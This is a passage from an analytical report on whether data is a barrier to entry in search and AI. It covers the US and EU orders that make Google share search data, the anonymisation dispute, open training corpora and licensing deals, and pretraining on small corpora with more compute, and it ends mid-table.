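Only a "Qualified Competitor" can get this data. To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to American national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or against it, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which explains the final judgment. Google wanted companies to prove all this again every year. The government called that red tape and preferred to investigate suspicious cases, but Mehta sided with Google because an audit would find misuse only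 after it had happened.

A chatbot company can qualify if answering questions on a wide range of topics is one of its product's main functions. Mehta said Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI would have no trouble getting recertified. Microsoft and OpenAI are already very large, so the remedy may help large challengers catch up more than it helps new companies start.

Google asked Mehta in January 2026 to postpone the sharing while it appealed, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reported that he refused because the details were still unsettled and Google could not yet show what harm it would suffer, but that he left Google free to ask again. In May Google filed a brief asking the appeals court to overturn both the monopoly ruling and the remedy, AlgeriaTech reported. The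 government has appealed too, and the parties asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026. If the monopoly ruling is overturned, Google will almost certainly no longer have to share its data.

### Google's first European dataset

The European duty does not depend on proof that Google broke the law. The Digital Markets Act, which the EU passed in 2022, sets duties for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. Under Article 6(11), a gatekeeper with a search engine must, on request, give any rival search engine access to its ranking, query, click and view data. The terms must be "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory", and the gatekeeper must anonymise users' personal data.

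Google started offering a dataset in March 2024, the day before the duty took effect. According to the trade publication PPC Land's account of the Commission's reasoning, Google anonymised the data by releasing a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It then released the figures for a search result only if at least five signed-in users had seen it.

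To see how the 30-user rule affects rare queries, suppose 1,000 different signed-in users each make one search over 13 months.

| Users who typed the query | Queries of this kind | Searches | Does Google release them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 2 | 450 | Yes |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | Yes |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | No |
| 1 | 250 | 250 | No |
| Total | 277 | 1,000 | 7 queries, 650 searches |

The rule deletes only 35% of the searches but more than 97% of the distinct queries. The seven queries that remain are the popular ones, which a small search engine can already answer from its own clicks. The real figures were similar, as Google told the Commission that its two rules together removed 30 to 40% of search volume and 90 to 100% of distinct queries.

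The data were also old and expensive. Google released them every three months, so they were 4.5 months old on average when they arrived. Even for a company with less than €50 million in revenue, one full quarterly dataset cost about €1.6 million. A search engine with €20 million in annual revenue would have had to spend nearly a third of that revenue on a year of data. After two years Google had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample.

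### The Commission's new rules

The Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 replaces most of this. The table compares Google's offer with the new rules, as PPC Land reports them.

| | Google's offer | The Commission's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Test for releasing a query | 30 users typed the identical query | More than 50 users typed each word or name in it |
| Distinct queries this removes | 90–100% | 10–20% |
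| Form | Three-month totals | Individual searches, in daily batches |
| Age | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Location | Country | Region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| What users did | Number of clicks | Order and length of clicks, returns to the results page, scrolling, hovering |
| Maximum access | Three years | Five years |
| Price | €1.50–€9 per thousand queries | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |

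Suppose a woman in Ghent types "accordion repair" on her phone, clicks on nothing, and then types "accordion repair ghent". Under the new anonymisation, Google first removes her account name, network address, device number and the exact time of each search, keeping only the day. This stops anyone from using those details to collect everything she searched for.

Google breaks each query into names, addresses, phone numbers and single words, and checks every piece against a list of those that more than 50 signed-in users have searched for in the past 13 months. In the query "accordion repair ghent", every word passes, so Google keeps the query even if nobody else has ever typed the three together. If the user had added a parcel number, Google would have deleted the whole record. It also deletes roughly the longest 5% of queries in each language, since people sometimes paste private documents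 into the search box.

Next, Google replaces her location with her region and checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users there searched in the same language and on the same type of device that day. If not, it gives only the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* puts 95% of users in groups of at least 29,000. Finally, Google links her two queries because the second contains the first, so a rival can tell that "accordion repair" alone did not get her what she wanted. Google can link at most three queries this way.

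Google must also share where each result appeared on the page and whether it was an ad, but not which page the ad led to. The Commission includes the ads because click data is misleading without them. PPC Land cites the decision's example of the query "odm", which can refer to hockey results or to a type of manufacturer. If 70% of users click on a hockey ad, 10% on an ordinary hockey link and 20% on a link about manufacturers, a rival that cannot see the ad would conclude that most people want manufacturers, although 80% want hockey.

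Google had also argued that chatbot companies should not get the data because chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission replied that a chatbot that looks things up on the web contains a search engine, which crawls, indexes and ranks pages like any other. It also argued that Google's chatbots are better than their rivals at finding web content because of the data from Google Search. Chatbot companies may use the data to improve how their products find information, but not to train a general-purpose language model.

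An applicant must have run a search service in the EU for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must pass an independent audit before it gets any data and again every year, keep the data apart from its other systems, and delete them after 13 months. The Commission concedes that some genuine newcomers will not qualify. It suggests that they may be able to buy better results from companies that do qualify, though this would make a startup depend on another rival.

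### Price and delay

Google wanted to charge according to what the data were worth to the buyer. Under the new rules it can recover only the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital needed to do so. It may add a margin for very large buyers, but not for small and medium-sized companies. The recipients split the shared costs equally, so each will pay more if few apply. Google has until January 2027 to set the price, and a small search engine cannot yet judge whether it can afford the data.

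*The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a competition-law commentary published by Wolters Kluwer, argues that Google has every reason to delay sharing or make the data less useful, because it would earn almost nothing and would strengthen its rivals. A company that licenses its patents, by contrast, usually wants more customers, and regulators worry that it will charge too much. The Commission has not provided temporary access while the two sides argue about price, and nobody independent has to check Google's accounts, though the Commission may audit them itself. The commentary also objects that Google decides whether an applicant is controlled by a risky foreign state, which it considers a judgement for governments. The objection about incentives seems the strongest, since Google's first dataset formally complied with the duty to share but almost nobody wanted it.

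### The dispute over privacy

Google's main objection is that the data are not anonymous. In April 2026 it told Politico that its security team had needed less than two hours to undo the Commission's draft anonymisation method and connect searches to named people, in some cases revealing details such as a pregnancy. Its lawyers argued that the data must be anonymous before they leave Google, and that no contract can make up for weak anonymisation. They added that the recipients are search engines with their own logs on many of the same people, and will inevitably combine the two.

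The Commission reads Article 6(11) as protecting the person who typed the query, so a search for a footballer's name can stay in the data as long as nobody can tell who made the search. Google's method instead removed all personal information from queries, which is one reason it deleted so much. The Commission accepts that the technical steps leave some risk, and relies on audits and contracts to make that risk insignificant. CIPL's *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) supports the data sharing and treats the standard of anonymisation as the open question.

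The Commission used a test from its outside experts. Under this test, the risk is too high if an attacker can probably find some of a chosen person's searches, can probably identify who made a randomly chosen search, or can identify large numbers of people by simple methods. The Commission argued that Google had proved little by this test, because its team of 10 to 15 engineers had looked for the worst cases, with none of the controls that recipients must have, and had not shown how often an attack would succeed.

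The privacy researcher Ted makes much the same argument in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, and adds that Google largely did not check whether its identifications were right. The Commission paid Ted to help design the method, but not to write the post. Ted also acknowledges that Google's experiments exposed real weaknesses. In response, the Commission removed the addresses of ads, made the regions larger and, as Wolters Kluwer reports, raised the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000.

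The Commission's own evidence has gaps too. Its experts mainly tried to work out which searches came from the same person, because such links had exposed people before. In 2006 AOL published search logs with numbers in place of names, and journalists identified people by reading all the searches listed under one number. The experts had a language model group searches that might belong together. They then checked by hand the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups, and none directly identified anyone. Linking unrelated searches, which would build the most revealing profile, worked little better than guessing, but the success rate for very similar searches in a group of 5,000 was about 50%. The experts' report had put that rate at 20%, a mistake that Google caught.

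Neither side has shown how many people an attacker could identify under the final rules. Google found around 2,400 queries containing both a name and an exact address in one week of European data, or about 125,000 a year. But it did not apply the 50-user test, which would remove most private addresses, and people who search for a name and address are often looking for somebody else. The test would still leave queries in which every word is common but the combination is unique. The Wolters Kluwer commentator considers this an unsolved risk, since such a query could point to one person. These are also the queries that make the data valuable. The Commission calculated that 80 to 90% of distinct queries over 13 months were each entered by only one user, so a rule strict enough to remove every unique combination would produce a dataset like the earlier one, which nobody bought.

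As a compromise, Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. In an example from the decision, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", so a rival would no longer know that the person wanted a bus.

Both sides have also spent money to make their case. According to PPC Land, Google contacted more than 60 outside parties during the Commission's public consultation and paid several of those who responded. The Commission says it judged every response on its merits.

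On 29 September 2026 Google challenged the decision at the EU's General Court. Google executive Nick Fox warned that hackers could steal the queries once they left Google's data centres (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). Google has also asked the court to suspend the order while the case continues, arguing that it "risks serious harm" to Europeans' privacy, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). If the court refuses and Google does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

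### What Google keeps, and how to tell whether sharing works

Neither order makes Google hand over its algorithms. In Europe, Google also keeps full search histories to itself, and Schäfer and Sapi's results suggest that these histories are part of what makes each additional user valuable. The Commission has put off deciding how Google should share data from its chatbot, Gemini, although it considers Gemini a way into Google Search. As more people search with chatbots, the European order will leave out a growing share of search data.

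Users' habits do not change either. The American judgment ends exclusive contracts, but Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers. Allcott and colleagues' model predicted that sharing click data would barely raise Bing's market share. The Knight-Georgetown Institute is more hopeful, and in its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) it expects the European measures to lower the barriers that scale creates. The two views are compatible, since a rival can get better at answering rare queries without many people noticing.

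Market share is therefore a poor early measure of success, and it would also mix the effect of the data with the effect of ending Google's exclusive contracts. The number of companies that buy the data is easier to interpret, because it can be compared with the one buyer that Google's own offer attracted. Better still, a recipient could repeat the Cliqz experiment by comparing people's ratings of its answers to rare queries with and without Google's data. If the ratings barely differ, Google's advantage must lie mainly in something the orders do not address.

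Another sign would be how many searches a rival answers from its own index, without buying results from Google or Microsoft. One company told the Commission that it is building an engine to handle about 80% of its traffic this way. The end of access after five years will be a harder test, because a company that has not used the data to win users will lack enough clicks of its own to learn from and will fall behind again. The Commission has to evaluate its measures by July 2028, at most eighteen months after the first companies receive data, which may be too early to tell whether they have worked.

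## Language models trained on openly available text

A language model learns in pretraining mostly from web pages, books and computer code, much of which anyone with a crawler can copy. The data gap should therefore be narrower here than in search, where a rival engine needs click records that only Google collects. Since 2025 several small teams have tested this by training models on text that anyone can download.

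### How much text there is and who uses it

Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens in 2023, Llama 3.1 on about 16 trillion in 2024 and Llama 4 on about 30 trillion in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the datasets used to train language models have grown 3.7-fold a year.

Newcomers can download corpora of roughly similar size. In 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, published FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Swiss researchers trained the first version of the model on 15 trillion openly documented tokens. Ai2 (2025), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released all 5.9 trillion tokens of its Dolma 3 corpus.

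| Text | Tokens | Can others use it? |
|---|---|---|
| All public text good enough for training (estimate) | 300 trillion | Yes, if they can collect and clean it |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 36 trillion | No |
| Llama 4 (Meta, 2025) | 30 trillion | No |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 16 trillion | No |
| FineWeb (Hugging Face, 2024) | 15 trillion | Yes |
| Apertus 1.0 (Switzerland, 2025) | 15 trillion | Yes |
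| Dolma 3 (Ai2, 2025) | 5.9 trillion | Yes |
| Common Pile (2025), 8 terabytes | roughly 2 trillion | Yes, and all of it under open licences |

The estimate in the first row comes from Epoch AI, which in June 2024 gave a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. The estimate counts only human-written text and allows for training on the same text several times. Epoch AI expected developers to use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. In 2022, it had forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2024. It revised the date after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than hand-picked sources, and that models could be trained on the same text more than once without much harm.

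If the largest datasets kept growing 3.7-fold a year after Qwen3, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2026. But in mid-2025, soon after Qwen3, Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 on 16 trillion tokens and Zhipu AI reported training GLM 4.5 on 23 trillion, both fewer than Qwen3 used. Either growth has slowed or the firms sustaining it don't publish their figures.

Leading laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose very little, and rarely publish even a token count for their strongest models. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation for 41 releases of downloadable models, the more open part of the industry, on 24 points about pretraining. Of the 27 releases that shared weights but little else, 23 gave the size of the dataset, five explained how the developer had acquired it, and none gave an adequate breakdown by subject.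 Disclosure often got worse over time. Meta listed the sources of Llama 1's training data and the share from each, but its reports on later versions contain no equivalent list.

An entrant can compare its corpus with those of some leading developers by size, but hardly at all by content. Outsiders can't tell how much of a leading model's quality comes from text that only its developer holds.

### Turning a web crawl into a training corpus

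Most open web corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering. Much of that text is menus, adverts, spam and copies of other pages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes fairly typical steps for turning raw text into useful training data.

First, a program extracts the article from a web page, leaving out menus and cookie notices. Filtering then removes whole documents. Kandpal and colleagues used small classifiers to remove text in languages other than English, noisy web pages and abusive language, and another test to remove scanned documents full of misread characters. They also replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders.

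Then they removed duplicates, because repeated text makes a model worse and more likely to memorise. They treated two documents as duplicates if more than 90% of their 20-word sequences matched. A 500-word news story contains 481 such sequences. If another site republishes the story with one word changed in the middle, 20 sequences differ and 96% still match, so they remove one copy. If the site changes three words in different places, only 88% match and they keep both copies.

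Finally, a developer has to decide how much of each source to use in training. Patents are the second-largest source in the Common Pile, so if every source were used in proportion to its size, much of the training text would be patent claims. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source and gave more weight to the sources that had produced better models. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, they trained on the favoured sources up to six times.

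All this takes an entrant time and compute, but a small team can manage it, partly because others publish their cleaned corpora. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 12.75 trillion tokens and changed the mixture several times during training, partly because better public datasets had come out. For its next model, with 32 billion parameters, it was down to one full-time engineer. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the model beat Google's own Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 tests. Google published the account to promote the chips Marin used, and such a run takes more than one engineer and free advice from doctoral students, but the labour does not look prohibitive.

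A startup can also hire a specialist firm to curate its training data. DatologyAI curated 17 trillion tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity Large model, more than 8 trillion of them machine-written.

### The Common Pile experiment

Most large corpora include copyrighted pages whose owners never agreed to AI training. Kandpal and colleagues asked whether a developer could do without them. They collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and share it for any purpose. The collection includes research papers, government documents, court decisions, old books, wikis, open-source code and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

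Openly licensed web pages were hard to identify because a Creative Commons notice may cover only a photograph on the page. The researchers searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for these notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. They excluded sources whose licence labels they did not trust. They also excluded text written by language models, since the law has not settled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce openly licensed text.

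The Common Pile paper compares its corpus with others by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The Common Pile model scored higher than models trained on three earlier collections of openly licensed text on every test. It also scored higher on all but two tests than the model trained on the Pile, an older mixed corpus that includes unlicensed text. The model trained on FineWeb, which takes web pages regardless of licence, scored highest on most tests, although the Common Pile model came first on scientific and academic knowledge. The Common Pile model did much worse on everyday common sense, possibly because its corpus contains few personal blogs, hobby pages or sports reports.

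The researchers then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and beat Llama 1 7B and other models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. It did much better than they did on code but worse on common sense. The second was trained on 2 trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2 7B and with similar models from Ai2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

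These comparisons probably overstate the quality of the openly licensed text a little, because Kandpal and colleagues cleaned and mixed their data with methods that came after Meta released Llama 1 and Llama 2 in 2023. The test on the 1.7-billion-parameter models is fairer because only the text differed, and the models trained on unrestricted web text usually performed better.

The supply of text also ran short. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the researchers used the same mixture twice, so some sources appeared as many as 16 times in the training data. They think a better mixture would have improved the result. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests. A developer who uses only openly licensed text could therefore roughly match Meta's small models of 2023 in 2025, but would need much more text to go further.

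### The best models trained on public data

Developers who train on copyrighted web pages have done better. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its data, code and weights. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, with about a sixth of the tokens and therefore about a sixth of the pretraining compute. Its fine-tuning data are also public, but they include reasoning written by stronger models, so some of its ability comes from those models.

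The K2 team at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reported in *K2-V2* (2025) that its fully open 70-billion-parameter model beat Qwen2.5-72B and approached the much larger Qwen3-235B. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token and matches or beats open-weight models that use a similar number.

The largest entry of 2026 is K2 Horizon, a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI (2026) said in September that it was releasing the training data with every model. But on its page for the smallest model, *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF*, IFM promises to release the data later. IFM also trained that model partly on the outputs of teacher models, so it did not learn from public text alone.

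Adding two gaps suggests that models trained on openly available text trail the leaders by roughly 11 months. Olmo 3 came close to Qwen 3 32B about seven months after Alibaba released it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose developers mostly keep their data private, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The true gap is probably longer, because Alibaba already had a bigger and better Qwen 3 model in April 2025. The newsletter Interconnects warns that such indexes may misjudge the gap, because they run models in a simple test setup instead of the coding tools that developers train them to use.

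Compute probably explains much of the gap between Olmo 3 and larger models. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which puts Olmo 3 at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI lists 5.2 × 10²⁵, about 46 times as much, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta previewed seven months before Olmo 3 was released. Olmo 3 nearly matched a rival that had six times its compute, so a lack of public text does not seem to have held it back. *Introducing Olmicro* presents Ai2's newest fully open models, which have at most 2.7 billion parameters so that researchers can study them on modest compute.

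The Apertus team concedes that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, and compute doesn't fully explain the gap. The largest Apertus 1.0 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same as Meta's Llama 3 70B, so it needed about the same amount of compute for pretraining. But Apertus spread its tokens over more than 1,000 languages, and its developers left out pages whose owners had objected to AI crawlers. Fine-tuning, on which companies spend heavily, may also account for some of the difference.

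### Crawler blocks, licences and settlements

The public web is becoming harder to copy. Many more sites began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied C4, a widely used web corpus that Google built in 2019. They found that within a year, restrictions had closed off about 5% of its text to AI crawlers, and 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sites. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

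Blocking crawlers hurts newcomers more than incumbents. A company that crawled the web before 2023 still has its copies, while a newcomer depends on what Common Crawl and others saved. Sites also have less reason to block Google's main crawler than an unknown one, because blocking Google's would remove them from the search results that bring them readers.

So far, excluding pages whose owners have opted out seems to do little harm to general models. Dongyang Fan and colleagues, in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without such pages. General knowledge hardly suffered, but the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the researchers excluded the major publishers. An entrant selling a medical product may therefore be hurt much more by the loss of these pages than one building a general chatbot.

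Some collections have closed altogether. Copyright complaints forced hosts to take down the Pile. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that the public licence for the full text of the Finnish news agency's archive ended in February 2025, a serious loss because Finnish has few large collections of news.

Meanwhile, large firms have begun to pay for training text. Reuters reported the price of the Reddit deal below, and the Wall Street Journal reported the prices of the two newspaper deals.

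| Date | Who pays whom | Price |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google pays Reddit | About $60 million a year |
| May 2024 | OpenAI pays News Corp | More than $250 million over five years |
| July 2025 | Amazon pays the New York Times | $20–25 million a year |
| September 2025 | Anthropic settles with authors and publishers | $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books |

Few startups could afford these sums. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* lists what independent developers had raised by March 2024: $5 billion for Anthropic, $553 million for the French company Mistral and $435 million for the Canadian company Cohere. The book settlement, which received final court approval in July 2026, was 2.7 times what Mistral had raised. Reddit's fee alone would have used up Cohere's funds in about seven years.

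A newcomer would not necessarily have to pay as much as Anthropic did in its settlement. The company paid because it had downloaded pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that it could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned. If other courts agree, an entrant could buy half a million second-hand books for $10 million, assuming $20 each, plus the cost of scanning them.

News licences are also moving away from pretraining, a shift that Rob Kelly, who has logged the deals, explains in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Publishers increasingly charge for the use of their articles in a chatbot's answers. Yahoo recently became the first customer of a collective licence of this kind, according to Deck's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (2026). The licence pays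 publishers more when an AI answer draws more heavily on their work. Payment by use would suit a small company better than a lump sum, because its bill would start small.

The best-known publishers still tend to sign with the biggest developers. Condé Nast has a new multi-year deal with Meta, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). Anthropic, which had long argued that training is fair use, paid a news publisher for the first time when it signed with the Associated Press, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). Most publishers get no such offer. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, told AdNews that News Corp's deal was the exception (*AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry*, 2026).

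Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, reports that SPUR, which the New York Times has joined, wants publishers to agree on common standards for licences. Common standards could spare a newcomer hundreds of separate negotiations, but publishers that coordinate may also hold out for higher prices.

### Is the web common to all?

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that the leading laboratories' advantage in pretraining data was "largely illusory", because they train on web crawls, books and code that any team can process. Grogan adds that if a data advantage exists, it lies in what firms collect from customers once a model is in use.

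The evidence mostly suggests that access to general text is not a barrier to entry. Anyone can download 15 trillion cleaned tokens, about as much as Meta used for Llama 3, and Olmo 3 and Marin show that small groups can build good models with less. Entrants also benefit from diminishing returns to data. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, cutting the training text to a sixth raises the data-dependent part of the loss by only about two thirds.

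The argument is weaker for text that is not openly available. Google owns YouTube, whose terms forbid others to download its videos in bulk, while Kandpal and colleagues could use only the 470,000 hours they found under an open licence. Firms also hold private messages and emails, although Epoch AI doubts that they will use these at scale, because of legal obstacles and because the data is split among rival platforms. Grogan cannot know what the leading developers' corpora contain, since the developers don't publish them. The claim that access is equal was more accurate in 2022 than in 2026, because so many sites now block crawlers.

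### Competition authorities and their critics

In October 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission told the US Copyright Office that large technology companies control many of the inputs to AI, including "large stores of training data", and may use that control to entrench themselves. In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned that firms controlling critical inputs might restrict rivals' access to them. Its merger guidelines also treat customer data as a possible reason to shut rivals out. Both authorities worry that data from search, social media and other services could extend a company's dominance into AI, especially once public text runs short.

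Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, reply that OpenAI built the first hugely successful chatbot even though Google and Meta had far more data and Meta had perhaps the world's largest collection of real conversations. They argue that a firm needs much less data than the largest holders have, and that once it has enough, engineering matters more.

Abbott and Marar, of the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, add that 17 laboratories had built models that outperformed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. They argue that developers can scrape the web, use open corpora or buy from data brokers, and that data owners have an incentive to sell to small firms as well as large ones. They also fear that forcing platforms to share data would discourage companies from building platforms.

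OpenAI's success is good evidence that a company can start without a large stock of user data. But Microsoft invested about $14 billion in it, so its success is weak evidence that a startup could do the same if it had to pay for text from a much smaller budget. Most of the evidence also dates from before the blocks and licence fees became widespread. Abbott and Marar say that anyone can scrape the public posts on Facebook and Instagram that Meta trains on, but Meta's terms forbid automated collection without its permission.

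The dispute is partly about how to define a barrier to entry. Abbott and Marar count an entry cost as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be under a policy meant to remove it. By that definition, even a very expensive corpus might not be a barrier. George Stigler's older definition is a cost that entrants bear but established firms did not. Under it, the case for a barrier gets stronger each time a site that incumbents copied for free closes to newcomers or starts to charge.

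The size of that barrier will depend heavily on the courts. If judges keep finding that training on lawfully obtained text is fair use, entrants will pay mostly for compute and data cleaning. If judges require licences for ordinary web pages, incumbents can pay for them from existing revenue, while a startup would have to raise the money before it had a product to sell.

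## Training on a small corpus with much more computation

If text becomes expensive, an entrant could buy less of it and spend the money on computation instead. It could train on the same small corpus many times, use a larger model, or train several models and combine their predictions. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much each method helps, mostly with corpora of 100 million to a few billion tokens.

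### Why repetition helps and then hurts

Each training step changes a model's parameters only slightly, so the model learns only part of what it could from a passage in the first epoch, or full pass through the training text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training for up to about four epochs on a corpus is nearly as useful as training on the same total amount of new text.

In later passes over the corpus, the model increasingly memorizes the text itself. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The Harlow Gardening Club meeting began at 7:40." The model can learn that a time usually follows "meeting began at", which helps it predict new text, but it can also memorize that "7:40" follows this club's name, which helps only with this sentence. After enough repetitions, memorization dominates and the model gets worse at predicting text it has not seen, which is called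 overfitting. Larger models overfit sooner because they have more capacity to store such details.

Weight decay is the standard defence against memorisation. It shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero at every training step. Training keeps reinforcing a pattern that occurs throughout the corpus, but it reinforces a detail from one sentence only when that sentence comes round again, so the detail tends to fade. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. Its loss on new text was 3.88 with the usual weight decay and 3.42 with much stronger weight decay and retuned settings. They also trained models on a second copy of each passage with random tokens hidden, so that the models could rely less on memorised context. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but every step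 took more compute.

Another defence is an ensemble, in which a developer trains several models separately on the same text and averages their predictions. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If three models give the right token probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%, their losses are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.92, which average 1.61. The average probability is 23%, which gives a loss of 1.46. Averaging identical models would not lower the loss, so an ensemble works best when its models make different mistakes, as models that start from different random parameters usually do.

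### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford studied how good a model can get when the training text is fixed but computation is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about an 80,000th of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. They first tried the usual approach of training larger models with more passes over the text, keeping weight decay at the common value of 0.1. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each.

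They then tuned weight decay too, and the best values turned out to be 8 to 32 times the usual one.

| Parameters | Best number of passes, usual weight decay | Best number of passes, tuned weight decay | Tuned weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

With this change, every increase in model size lowered the loss. The largest model had 140 times as many parameters as would be optimal under the Chinchilla law for so little text.

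An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the team projected for a single model of any size. Ensembles worked best when their members overfitted slightly, so the team trained them with twice as many passes over the data and half the weight decay. One likely reason is that each model memorises different details, so averaging their predictions cancels some of the harm from overfitting.

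To express these gains as data, Kim and colleagues estimated how much text the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Method, using 200 million tokens | Text the usual recipe would need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 1.4 billion parameters | 418 million tokens | Measured |
| One model of unlimited size | 458 million | Extrapolated |
| Five models, 1.4 billion parameters each | 750 million | Measured |
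| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 1,034 million | Extrapolated |

The paper's headline figure, 5.17 times more data, comes from the ensemble in the last row. Nobody can train that ensemble, so the 3.75 times in the row above is a better guide to what a developer would get. The gain seems to hold as the corpus grows. When the team repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, loss fell at nearly the same rate under every method, which implies a roughly constant multiple. But they tested only an eightfold range of corpus sizes.

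An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of them, every time a customer uses it. To avoid this, the team had eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, and trained one model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. This is distillation, with the developer's own models as the teachers. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the best single model of that size 3.57 and the distilled model 3.36, so the distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. All eight models still had to be trained first. Distilling even one 300-million-parameter model into another of the same size produced a model that did much better than the original.

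The lower losses came with better results on three small tests of science and common sense, where the best ensemble beat the best model from the usual recipe by more than 9% on average. An entrant would also need computation to find good settings. The logs for *Pre-training under infinite compute* cover about 2,000 training runs.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

The research company Q Labs launched *NanoGPT Slowrun*, an open contest, on 26 February 2026. Entrants train on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, with almost no limit on training time, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. Q Labs' initial model had 2.7 billion parameters and a loss of 3.40. It trained for 47 minutes on eight graphics processors, at a cost of about $12.

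Contributors lowered this to 3.26 within a day by averaging eight models, and to 3.05 over the next three weeks. Training each new model partly on the previous one's predictions helped further, as did running some of the middle layers several times. By 19 March the best result came from an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total. Q Labs reported that it matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, ten times as much text.

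The run took about 44 hours on 16 processors, or some $1,350 at the price implied by the $12 figure. That is very little money for the equivalent of 900 million extra tokens, but the choice of baseline makes the gain look larger. The baseline is the standard model from nanochat, a simple open-source training program, and its loss is 4.73 when trained on only 100 million tokens. Measured against that baseline, the $12 model was already worth about 390 million tokens. The first fourfold gain therefore cost about $12, while the remaining factor of about 2.6 took more than 100 times as much processor time. Kim and colleagues found a smaller multiple partly because they measured their gains against a model that already repeated its text. Some of the Slowrun's gain also came from better model designs, which a developer with a billion tokens could use too.

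*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar ensemble of eight models with 1.8 billion parameters each. Each model passed over the 100 million tokens 32 times, and together they had a loss of 3.05. At six operations per parameter per token, training the ensemble would have taken about 2.8 × 10^20 operations.

| Training run, 1.8 billion parameters per model | Tokens processed | Operations |
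|---|---|---|
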